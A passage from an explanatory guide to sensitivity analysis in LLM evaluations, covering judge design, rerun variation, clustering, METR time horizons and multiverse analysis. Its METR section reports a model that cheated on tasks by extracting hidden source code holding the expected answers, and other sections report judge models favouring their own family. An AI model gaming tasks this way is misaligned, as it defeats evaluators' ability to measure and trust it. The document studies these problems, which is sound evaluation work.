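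The ranking of the models changed less than their scores. Kendall's rank correlation between prompts averaged 0.89, where 1 means that two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 means that they disagree on every pair. With six models, this means two prompts disagreed, on average, about fewer than one of the 15 pairs. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under every prompt. MiniMax M2's position as the safest is probably less stable than Zhang suggests, because in 51.5% of random resamples of the requests, at least two prompts disagreed about whether it was safer than GPT-4.1.

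### Changing the scale and the judge

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten judge models with human graders on about 500 sentences rated for toxicity and about 500 rated for sentiment. They combined the models with three prompt lengths and four rating scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), then converted every rating to the 1-to-7 scale. The judges' average ratings were typically only 0.11 points from the human average.

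Changing only the scale moved the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. The −3 to 3 scale caused most of this, probably because the judges treated 0 as "neutral" instead of moderately toxic. A harmless sentence should get −3, but a judge that gives it 0 has effectively rated it 4 out of 7. Excluding this scale reduced the average effect of changing scales from 0.19 points to 0.07. Few evaluators who thought it through would use negative numbers to rate toxicity, so the 0.93 overstates how much the choice between sensible scales matters.

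In the second task, the judges saw 600 difficult exam questions with the correct answers, and decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered each one correctly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff again used ten models and three lengths of prompt, this time with two levels of reasoning effort. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and reasoning effort made almost no difference. But judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of error. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52.4% with the longest. Accepting a wrong answer raises the measured score and rejecting a right one lowers it, so the score depends on the balance between the two. The table shows the effect, calculated from the study's error counts.

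| Judges | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers accepted (% of verdicts) | Right answers rejected (% of verdicts) | Error in measured score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, shortest prompt | 96.6% | 2.8 | 0.6 | +2.1 |
| All ten, longest prompt | 96.0% | 2.1 | 1.9 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all prompts | 94.1% | 5.8 | 0.2 | +5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, all prompts | 95.6% | 1.8 | 2.6 | −0.8 |

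The longest prompt led to slightly more mistakes but a more accurate score, because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. As graders, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra would give Gemini 3.1 Pro accuracy scores 6.4 points apart, more than A's lead over B. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may favour answers from another Google model.

The accuracy figures are probably too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct because at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on it, so a mistake shared by nearly all the judges would have counted as correct. On the other 47 answers, where people decided the correct verdict, the judges were right only 64.4% of the time.

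### Steady averages and changing verdicts

Unlike Zhang and the Stuttgart study, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) compared its changes with an unchanged rerun for every set-up. It used 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, with saved answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the average of the two verdicts gave a win, a tie or a loss.

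Yorke varied three parts of the judge's instructions: whether to use Arena-Hard's own criteria or put accuracy first, whether to reason before the verdict or give only the verdict, and whether the prompt described the task as coding assistance or gave no description. Yorke ran each of the eight resulting set-ups at least twice on the same day, at temperature zero.

Three runs of the default set-up gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, where 50 would mean that the two models were level. Yet any two of these runs disagreed, on average, about the outcome of 21.2% of the prompts. Yorke therefore measures each change of set-up by its excess over rerun disagreement:

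excess = *D*(new, default) − [*D*(new) + *D*(default)] / 2

Here *D*(new, default) is the share of outcomes that differ between a run of the new set-up and a run of the default. The other two terms are each set-up's rerun disagreement. For the accuracy-first criteria, the excess is 26.9 − (19.3 + 21.2)/2, or about 6.7 points.

| Change from the default | Change in score | Outcomes changed | New set-up's rerun disagreement | Excess (points) |
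|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Verdict only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |

A little algebra shows what the excess measures. Suppose that, on one prompt, the default gives a win, tie or loss with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and the new set-up with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃. Two default runs agree with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃², and a default run agrees with a new one with probability *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃. Putting these into the formula gives

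expected excess = ½ [(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)²]

The excess is 0 if the two set-ups have the same probabilities, and 1 if one always gives a win and the other always a tie. If the default gives a win 60% of the time and a tie 40%, and the new set-up always gives a win, the excess is 0.16, even though a win is the most likely outcome under both. The excess therefore includes changes in the judge's consistency, as Yorke acknowledges.

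The verdict-only set-up was much more consistent than the default, but much of the change came from ties, which rose from 18.5% of outcomes to 43.5%. Consistency alone doesn't make this a better judge, since a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent. Removing the reasoning may not have caused the effect either, because Yorke's verdict-only prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and correct mistakes.

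**Why the average score stays stable.** Between the default's first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome. Of these, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the score. Most were already close calls. When a separate run had scored a prompt as a tie, a rerun changed its outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% for prompts with a clear winner. Changing the judge can have a similar effect. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in an earlier experiment, the score moved by 0.2 points but 38.3% of the outcomes changed. Changes only cancel out when they go in both directions, so cancellation would not correct for Gemini 3.7 Flash's tendency to accept wrong answers.

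Other judges can be much steadier. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times at temperature zero, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed. Yorke's rate may be higher because the two models were evenly matched, each outcome combined two verdicts, and the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. Ayyagari also tested 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one. With the main judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only 8 held with every judge that evaluated them. Rerunning only the main judge would not have revealed that the other four depended on the choice of judge.

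How much it matters that verdicts change between runs depends on how the health service uses them. To choose between A and B, it needs only the average, so the changes are harmless if they cancel out. Rankings on a long leaderboard are less stable. In Yorke's three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models. If the health service instead uses the judge to decide which replies a doctor should review, each verdict matters, because a dangerous reply can pass on one run even when the average is steady. It could run the judge several times and send the doctor every reply that fails at least once, but this would still miss dangerous replies that the judge passes every time.

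### When graders agree and are wrong

Adding more judges catches fewer of these mistakes than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the most common choice among 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to do this less than once. Kohli estimates how many independent votes the panel is worth from the average correlation *r* between the judges' errors:

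effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are on questions without a clear answer.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff seem more optimistic, since averaging the ratings of three different models brought the result about a third closer to the human average. But they compared these groups of three with a typical single judge, while Kohli compared the panel with the best one. Some of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges also tended to rate too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled, whereas Kohli's judges tended to make the same mistakes.

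A judge model can also favour whichever chatbot shares more of its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

To find out, the health service needs doctors to grade some of the replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct a judge's score with such a sample. Let *q*₁ be the share of right replies that the judge accepts and *q*₀ the share of wrong replies that it rejects. Then

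true accuracy = (judge's score + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In one of their examples, *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7. Correcting for this judge's errors raises A's accuracy from 84% to 90% and B's from 78% to 80%, so A's lead grows from 6 points to 10. But if the judge rejects only 40% of A's wrong replies, while treating B as before, A's true accuracy is also 80%, and its entire lead came from the judge's leniency. The doctors should therefore grade replies from both chatbots, without knowing which chatbot wrote each reply.

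A small sample gives only a rough correction. If doctors had graded 100 of A's right replies and 100 of its wrong ones, Lee and colleagues' method would give an interval about 18 points wide, even with unlimited test questions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler correction, which subtracts the judge's average error on the human-graded sample from the judge's score. With the same judge and 200 randomly chosen replies, this interval would be 9 to 10 points wide. The simpler method needs a sample that resembles the full test, whereas Lee and colleagues' method still works if the sample has a different share of right replies. Both intervals are too wide for the health service's 3-point margin, but narrow enough to expose a judge that strongly favours one chatbot.

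The result also depends on who grades the sample. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings but only 0.04 with the crowdworkers' ratings. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended mainly on which article was being summarized and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. An evaluator who checked only whether the crowdworkers agreed with each other would have considered them reliable, even though their ratings were almost useless for comparing the systems.

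## Changing the statistical analysis

After graders have marked the chatbots' replies, an evaluator can still reach a different result by analysing the marks differently. This is the easiest kind of check to run because it needs no new replies or marks. But many alternative analyses are worse than the primary one, and a few show that the primary one was wrong.

### Pairs and groups of questions

The health service's interval of 0.5 to 11.5 points for A's lead uses the fact that both chatbots answered the same questions. An unpaired analysis ignores this. It combines the standard errors of the two scores (2.6 points for A and 2.9 for B) as if each chatbot had faced its own 200 questions, and the interval becomes −1.7 to 13.7. Miller gives the relation between the two analyses, where *r* is the correlation between the chatbots' marks:

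standard error of the lead = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B)

In the example *r* is 0.49, which reduces the standard error from 3.9 points to 2.8. The paired analysis is clearly better because the unpaired analysis ignores this correlation. The unpaired analysis makes sense only when the evaluator has only two published scores and their standard errors. Wang points out that *r* differs between pairs of models, so a leaderboard with a single error bar per model can't generally show whether two particular models differ.

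Without pairing, a gap between two models' scores can also come entirely from differences in the questions they were given. In Sarkar's table, two versions of the model MiniMax score 0.96 and 0.70 for consistency, but the first score comes from three prompts and the second from six. Both versions score a perfect 1 on the only two prompts that appear in both sets.

Suppose the health service's 200 questions came from 40 patient cases, with five questions about each. If A is accurate about the drug in one case, it may beat B on several of that case's questions, so the five results are not independent. Each question scores +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 otherwise. If these scores have a correlation of 0.2 within a case, the variance of A's lead grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the interval widens to −1.4 to 13.4. The 200 questions then give about as much information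 as 111 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.05 would bring the lower end of the interval down to zero.

If the health service wants to know about patients' questions in general, the clustered analysis should have been the primary one. The service collected the questions in cases, so the original analysis was wrong to treat them as independent. It would therefore be a mistake to report the clustered analysis as a sensitivity analysis that the finding failed. (If the service cared only about these 200 questions, the grouping wouldn't matter.) How to calculate the clustered interval is less certain. With only 40 cases, many statisticians would replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.02, which gives −1.6 to 13.6, and others would resample whole cases.

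Miller measured how grouped questions affect the standard errors of scores from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. On a third test the ratio was only 1.10. An evaluator can't apply these ratios to a comparison of two models, because some of the difficulty that questions share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The adjustment has to be calculated from the differences between the two models' scores on each question, and software such as *evalci* (2026) now handles both pairing and clustering.

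Some groups of related data points are easy to miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several paraphrases, so it resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, used ten test sets of social-media texts, one of which turned out to contain every text twice. They resampled groups of identical texts, since a duplicate adds no new evidence.

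### Refused and unreadable replies

The estimand should already specify how to count refusals. Unreadable replies are harder to handle, because the fault may lie with the chatbot or with the evaluator's software. Suppose the primary analysis counted six of B's replies as wrong because the software could not read them, and A got all six of those questions right.

| Treatment of the six replies | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead (points) | 95% interval |
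|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 22 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.5 to 11.5 |
| One right | 21 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.1 to 10.9 |
| Two right | 20 | 10 | 5.0 | −0.3 to 10.3 |
| All right | 16 | 10 | 3.0 | −2.0 to 8.0 |
| Questions dropped | 16 | 10 | 3.1 | −2.0 to 8.2 |

The difference between A and B stops being statistically significant if two of the six replies were correct. A tipping point like this is useful only if someone then assesses how plausible it is. B was right on 146 of the other 162 questions that A got right, so if the six replies were typical, about five of them were correct and the difference would not be significant. A's lead is more robust, because A stays ahead even if all six were correct.

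Unreadable replies may not be typical, though. Long, confused answers to hard questions are more likely to break the software than short, correct ones. One part of Sarkar's study was designed to produce 627 outputs but produced only 557. Sarkar warns that the other 70 were not missing at random, since a model that fails on a prompt once is more likely to fail on it again. Dropping the affected questions assumes that they resemble the rest. With only six replies, it would be better for someone to read them. If they are garbled text that a patient would also have seen, all six are real failures and the first row is correct.

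The software can also cause the failures. An earlier version of Sarkar's study reported that DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models were inaccessible. The client program stopped waiting after 60 seconds and recorded a connection error, so a model that reasoned for longer would have looked offline. In Sarkar's follow-up with 11 models, eight returned no valid answer when limited to 1,500 tokens, but all eight returned valid answers when allowed 8,000. By then the original DeepSeek model was no longer available, so Sarkar couldn't confirm the cause and withdrew the finding that the models were inaccessible.

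Sometimes the treatment hardly matters. Piccolo and colleagues counted invalid answers as errors, but the worst affected system gave only 9 in 50,532 requests.

### Weights and ranks

A leads by 20 points on the 50 questions about medicines and by 2.5 points each on children's illnesses and heart disease, but has no lead on skin problems or mental health. Its overall lead is 6 points if every question is weighted equally and 5 if every topic is. If 10% of real patients' questions are about medicines, and the other topics keep the same proportions relative to one another, the lead is 3.2 points, compared with 8.8 if 40% are about medicines.

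As with leaving out a topic, reweighting is a sensitivity analysis only when the right mix is uncertain, for example because two surveys of patients' questions disagree. Reweighting may also make little difference. When Sarkar broke down the disagreements between repeated runs by type, the share about the number of elements in a prompt's structure was between 47% and 49% under three ways of averaging.

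A metric can contain weights that are easy to overlook. Piccolo and colleagues had systems label texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, and measured them by macro-F1, which averages the scores for the four emotions. Each emotion's score depends on how many of its texts the system finds and how often it applies the label wrongly. The overall result is the plain average over ten test sets. Fear makes up 0.2% of one German collection, about one of the 439 texts in its test set, yet it accounts for a quarter of that set's score. A system's label for this single text could therefore move the set's score by up to 25 points and the overall average by up to 2.5, more than the 2-point difference that the researchers treat as negligible. It would be worth checking the results without this test set.

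**Averaging ranks.** Some comparisons rank the systems on each test and average the ranks. This prevents one test with widely spread scores from dominating the overall result, but it ignores the size of each win. System A's 20-point lead on medicines would count the same as its 2.5-point lead on heart disease.

Average ranks can also depend on which other systems took part. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B on three topics and loses to it on two. A is ahead, with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. If a chatbot C is added that comes last on the three topics A won and between B and A on the other two, A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6. B is now ahead, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed. Piccolo and colleagues cite a warning against tests based on average ranks and instead compare each pair of systems directly.

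### Showing that a result held

On the 150 questions that are not about medicines, A leads by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval of −4.5 to 7.2. The difference is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a 7-point lead for A, so they don't show that the two chatbots are equally good on these topics.

Showing that a difference is negligible requires an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses a margin, such as the health service's 3 points, then tests separately whether A's lead is below 3 points and whether B's lead is. If each test has a 5% error rate, both succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and 3. Here the interval is −3.6 to 6.2, so the result is inconclusive. With fewer than about 400 questions, the health service could not show equivalence even if it observed no difference.

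Piccolo and colleagues used this method with a margin of 2 points. They classified a comparison as equivalent if its 90% interval lay inside the margin. They classified each remaining comparison as different if the difference was significant, and otherwise as inconclusive. The equivalence check comes first because a large study can detect a difference too small to matter.

The researchers compared GPT-6 Luna with OpenAI Decisions, a service that runs on the same model but returns a probability for each option instead of text. The two agreed on most texts, so the 90% interval for their difference was only 1.2 points wide, and they counted as equivalent. The researchers also tested whether systems with no special training could match smaller models trained on each dataset. The best three scored about one point lower than the trained models on average, but these intervals were 4.5 to 5.8 points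 wide. Equivalence required an interval that fit between −2 and 2, a range of 4 points, so these comparisons could not have shown it whatever the observed difference. For a good chance of showing it, the researchers would have needed test sets four to seven times larger, even if the true difference were zero.

Piccolo and colleagues reported this result as inconclusive and added that the data could not rule out a gap of 4 to 5 points. A study without an equivalence test might have reported "no significant difference" and left readers to assume that training was unnecessary. The researchers also gave results for margins of 1 and 3 points, which is sensible because any margin is partly a matter of judgement.

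Equivalence tests are a demanding standard for sensitivity analyses. When the health service rewords its prompt, it could require the whole 90% interval for the change in A's lead, not just the observed change, to lie within 3 points of zero. With the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, a rewording that had no effect would then pass only 37% of the time with five runs of each prompt, and 82% of the time with ten. A failure with five runs would therefore be better evidence that the study was too small than that the rewording mattered.

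### Choices that nobody recorded

In a self-audit published in September 2026, Sarkar examined seven of the study's own claims and assumptions, mostly by reanalysing saved outputs. Only one, that the lowest-ranked model was the least consistent of the eight, remained strongly supported.

Sarkar had not recorded the rule for merging rounds of testing. The first check of this rule was misleading because it replaced only one row of the table. It suggested that seven of the eight rows agreed and that the headline result moved by 4 points. When Sarkar applied the alternative rule to the whole table, four rows changed and the headline result moved by 7 points.

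The code also differed from the documentation in its test of how many runs an average needs to settle. The documentation described the tolerance as relative, so 0.05 would mean 5% of the average, but the code used an absolute tolerance of 0.05 elements. This was far stricter, since the averages ranged from 5.3 to 18 elements. The average settled before the final run in 80 of 98 cases under the documented rule, but in only 50 under the rule in the code.

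This was a small study of an unusual task, with 22 prompts in the main table, and Sarkar doesn't claim to know how common such problems are. Sarkar had kept the raw outputs and found the problems by recalculating everything, which a reader with only the final table could not have done.

### Changing the statistical model

An evaluator can also replace a simple average with a statistical model. Keller and colleagues analyzed 22 language models on three benchmarks using a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. Its estimates of accuracy across similar questions were close to the simple averages but had narrower uncertainty intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine, so an evaluator who uses such a model should check those assumptions and report the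 simpler analysis alongside it.

The choice of model matters more when the result depends on a fitted curve. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a system is predicted to complete half the time. METR gives each system 228 tasks, mostly in software, and fits

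probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's latest capability update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, has a separate section for robustness checks.

In March, METR (2026) tested many of the choices behind the horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 then had the longest, at about 12 hours.

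| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent systems' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the fitting method | Down by up to 20% |
| Using other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% |
| Using only tasks that are not public | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | Down about 30%, but possibly anything from 0 to 60% |
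| Dropping the weights that limit the influence of large groups of similar tasks | Less than 10% |

METR is somewhat reassured that reasonable choices generally kept the results inside the confidence intervals. This is a lenient criterion, because the intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. They are so wide mainly because a different set of tasks could have given a very different result, whereas most of these checks reanalyse the same tasks. Most of the changes also lowered the estimates, which suggests that the originals were too high. When METR used only private tasks and adjusted for errors in the human times, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original figure.

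In the most revealing test, METR hypothetically changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had predicted almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there made the whole curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The measure is faulty because it can fall when performance improves, which is a stronger criticism than showing that the result depends on the choice of curve.

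When reasonable analyses disagree, testing how well each predicts held-out results can help researchers choose between them. METR left out one group of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve and predicted the missing results. The predictions were best when the curves for all AI systems had the same steepness *β*. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed that this version beat METR's original on 11 of 12 measures, then improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

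**Levels and trends.** METR is best known for finding that time horizons have grown exponentially, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats the times humans took on the tasks. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's checks lowered them, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time is steadier than the horizons because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change it. A bias that grew with task length could still distort it, for example if METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility but could not test it with the available data.

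Estimates of the 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, are less settled. METR's alternative curves raised them by up to 100%. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures are roughly ten times too high because they don't account for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

The largest differences came from choosing which results to count. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures, METR's usual rule, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because no data remained for several of the long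 tasks. As with the unreadable replies, discarding the problem cases was not a neutral choice. METR considered none of the three figures robust and judged the model's abilities from other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

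## Varying many choices together

Most of the checks so far change one choice at a time. That is enough when the separate effects predict the combined one. Two of METR's corrections to Opus 4.6's time horizon lowered it by 40% and about 30% when applied separately. Together they lowered it by about 56%, close to the 58% calculated from the separate effects. But choices can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on another, and a finding that holds when each choice is changed alone can fail when two are changed together.

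### Two changes that interact

Suppose the health service tries a second judge model and a new wording with a request for "a clear answer". The table shows A's lead over B in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| New wording | 5.0 | −2.0 |

The new wording alone reduces A's lead by 1 point and the second judge alone reduces it by 1.5, so each change passes the 3-point margin. With both changes, B leads by 2 points, although A would still lead by 3.5 if the effects added up. This may be because A writes shorter replies under the new wording and often omits the advice on when to see a doctor. The first judge would ignore the omission and the second would mark it as an error. Under the original wording A would include the advice, so the judges would rarely disagree.

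The interaction is the difference between the predicted 3.5 points and the actual −2, or 5.5 points. It is harder to measure than a single change because it combines four results instead of two. With the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, it would have a standard deviation of 4.5 points with single runs and 2 points with five. (The figures are lower if both judges grade the same saved replies.)

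Real evaluations contain interactions at least this large. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) audited three models for deception in conversation. A language model played the user in 120 conversations with each audited model, and three judge models each marked all of the conversations. The table gives the percentage of conversations that each judge found acceptable.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 audited | Opus-4.7 audited | Grok-4.3 audited |
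|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus-4.7 as judge | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok-4.3 as judge | 95 | 99 | 97 |

Switching between the first two judges changes GPT-5.5's result by 2 points but Opus-4.7's by 33, turning Opus-4.7's 18-point deficit against GPT-5.5 into a 17-point lead. An evaluator who tested the choice of judge only on GPT-5.5 could miss this effect. Rerunning GPT-5.5's conversations under fixed settings gave rates between 82% and 87%, so ordinary variation is very unlikely to explain a 33-point change. Each of the first two judges ranked its own model first, which suggests favouritism, though these are only two cases. The third judge's scores are too close together to rank the models.

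The effect of rewording a judge's instructions also depends on which model is the judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared nine ways of prompting four judge models in 27 languages. The interaction between judge and prompting method was larger than the average effect of the method, so an evaluator who finds a good prompt for one judge can't assume it will suit another. The method whose scores varied least between languages was not the one that agreed best with people, so stability was a poor guide to quality.

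### Running every combination

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. They demonstrated it on a published study of 275 women, which had found that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more so (*p* = 0.012). The original researchers had made at least five debatable choices when preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" is single. Steegen et al. took many of the alternatives from the same researchers' earlier papers. The options made 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent, for example because they used one estimate of a woman's cycle length to exclude her and a different one to date her next period. Of the remaining 120, only 7 gave a significant result,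 which is about the number expected by chance (5% of 120 is 6).

To do the same, the health service starts by listing its choices and the options for each.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The original, the new wording and three others | 5 |
| Metric | All four facts in the rubric; at least three; share of facts | 3 |
| Grader | First judge; second judge | 2 |
| Exclusions | None; unreadable replies; unreadable replies and ambiguous questions | 3 |
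| Questions | The original 200; another 200 from the same collection | 2 |

Next it removes any option that it couldn't defend or that would change the estimand. This excludes the earlier wording that demanded a one-sentence answer, because one sentence seldom has room for four facts. If the health service has already decided that patients need all four facts, the other two metrics are removed too, leaving 60 specifications. Suppose it has not decided. Short et al. (2026) point out in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that researchers can often defend such choices on methodological grounds but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

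The third step is to remove combinations that contradict each other, as Steegen et al. did. There are none here, so 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 180 specifications remain. The last step is to run them all, which is less work than it sounds because only the prompts and question sets need new replies. Each chatbot answers ten sets of 200 questions, so the two produce 4,000 replies in total. Two judges then assess every reply, making 8,000 assessments, and a computer can calculate the metrics and apply the exclusions in seconds.

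Suppose A leads in 162 specifications and B in 18. All 18 combine the new wording with the second judge, and they cover every combination of metric, exclusion rule and question set (3 × 3 × 2 = 18). Changing one choice at a time would have tested ten alternatives to the primary analysis, and A would have led in all of them. Knowing which specifications favor B is more useful to the health service than knowing how many do, because it can then keep the new wording out of its app or ask doctors which judge is right about the missing advice.

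A multiverse can also strengthen a finding. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, reanalysed a study that found news outlets cover China more when their country trades more with it. They tried 144 combinations of choices, and every estimate was positive, although some uncertainty intervals included zero. The direction of the result is therefore much more secure than its statistical strength. Linde and colleagues also recommend reporting combinations that fail to run. In a chatbot study, a combination might fail because a high reasoning setting makes the model reach its token limit before answering.

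### Specification curves and their joint test

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed specification curve analysis, which adds a standard plot and a statistical test. The evaluator plots the results in order of size, usually with their intervals, and marks the choices that produced each result below it. In the health service's plot, the marks for the new wording and the second judge would both appear under each of the 18 lowest points.

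The specifications reuse the same replies, so a hundred statistically significant points should not be counted as a hundred independent findings. The joint test accounts for this overlap by calculating what the whole curve would look like if there were no effect.

If A and B were interchangeable, it wouldn't matter which chatbot's name was on which replies. The evaluator therefore tosses a coin for each question and, if it lands heads, swaps the two names on all replies to that question, in every specification at once. If the questions come in patient cases, one toss should cover a whole case. The evaluator then recalculates all 180 leads, records their median, and repeats the process 1,000 times. If the real median is 4.5 points and only 2 of the 1,000 shuffled medians are at least as far from zero, the *p*-value is (2 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.003, because the usual calculation counts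 the real result as one more shuffle.

Such a small value is good evidence that the chatbots are not interchangeable. It doesn't show that A is better under every specification, since B would still lead in the same 18. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman report similar concerns about whether the hypothesis behind the test is sensible and whether it matches how researchers tend to interpret the result.

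*Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models on four safety benchmarks and had 60,112 graded replies after exclusions. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into one or more calls. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, answers them in separate calls and combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe replies by 7.3 percentage points.

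The primary curve has 18 specifications. Each uses all four benchmarks or leaves out one of two particular benchmarks, uses all six models or leaves out one of two particular models, and either counts unreadable replies as unsafe or drops them. In all 18, map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe reply, to between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds without a scaffold. A broader exploratory curve varied nine choices across 384 specifications. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe reply in 249 of the 256 specifications that included it, and the reduction was significant in 233.

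The agreement among the 18 specifications is weaker evidence than it looks, because each leaves out at most one benchmark and one model, so they mostly reanalyse the same replies. They also share one version of map-reduce, which rarely passed the multiple-choice options on to the separate calls. A further experiment put the options back for 200 questions and five models. Four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. This result is much better evidence of why map-reduce did badly than either curve, since neither tested the effect of the missing options.

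The result for another scaffold, in which a second call criticises the first one's reply, depended heavily on the choice of specifications. The main analysis found a small but significant loss of 0.8 points, while 74.2% of the specifications in the exploratory curve showed a significant improvement. Either result alone would make the scaffold's effect seem more settled than it is.

The original plan listed 29 choices and called for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, with 500 shuffles for a joint test. The finished study has no such test, and it warns that its counts of significant results can't replace one. An early version of the primary curve also contained an error that agreement among specifications could not have revealed, because it affected all of them. The analysis did not account for the same questions recurring across models and scaffolds, and fixing this made 13 of the 54 comparisons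 newly significant.

### How much each choice contributes

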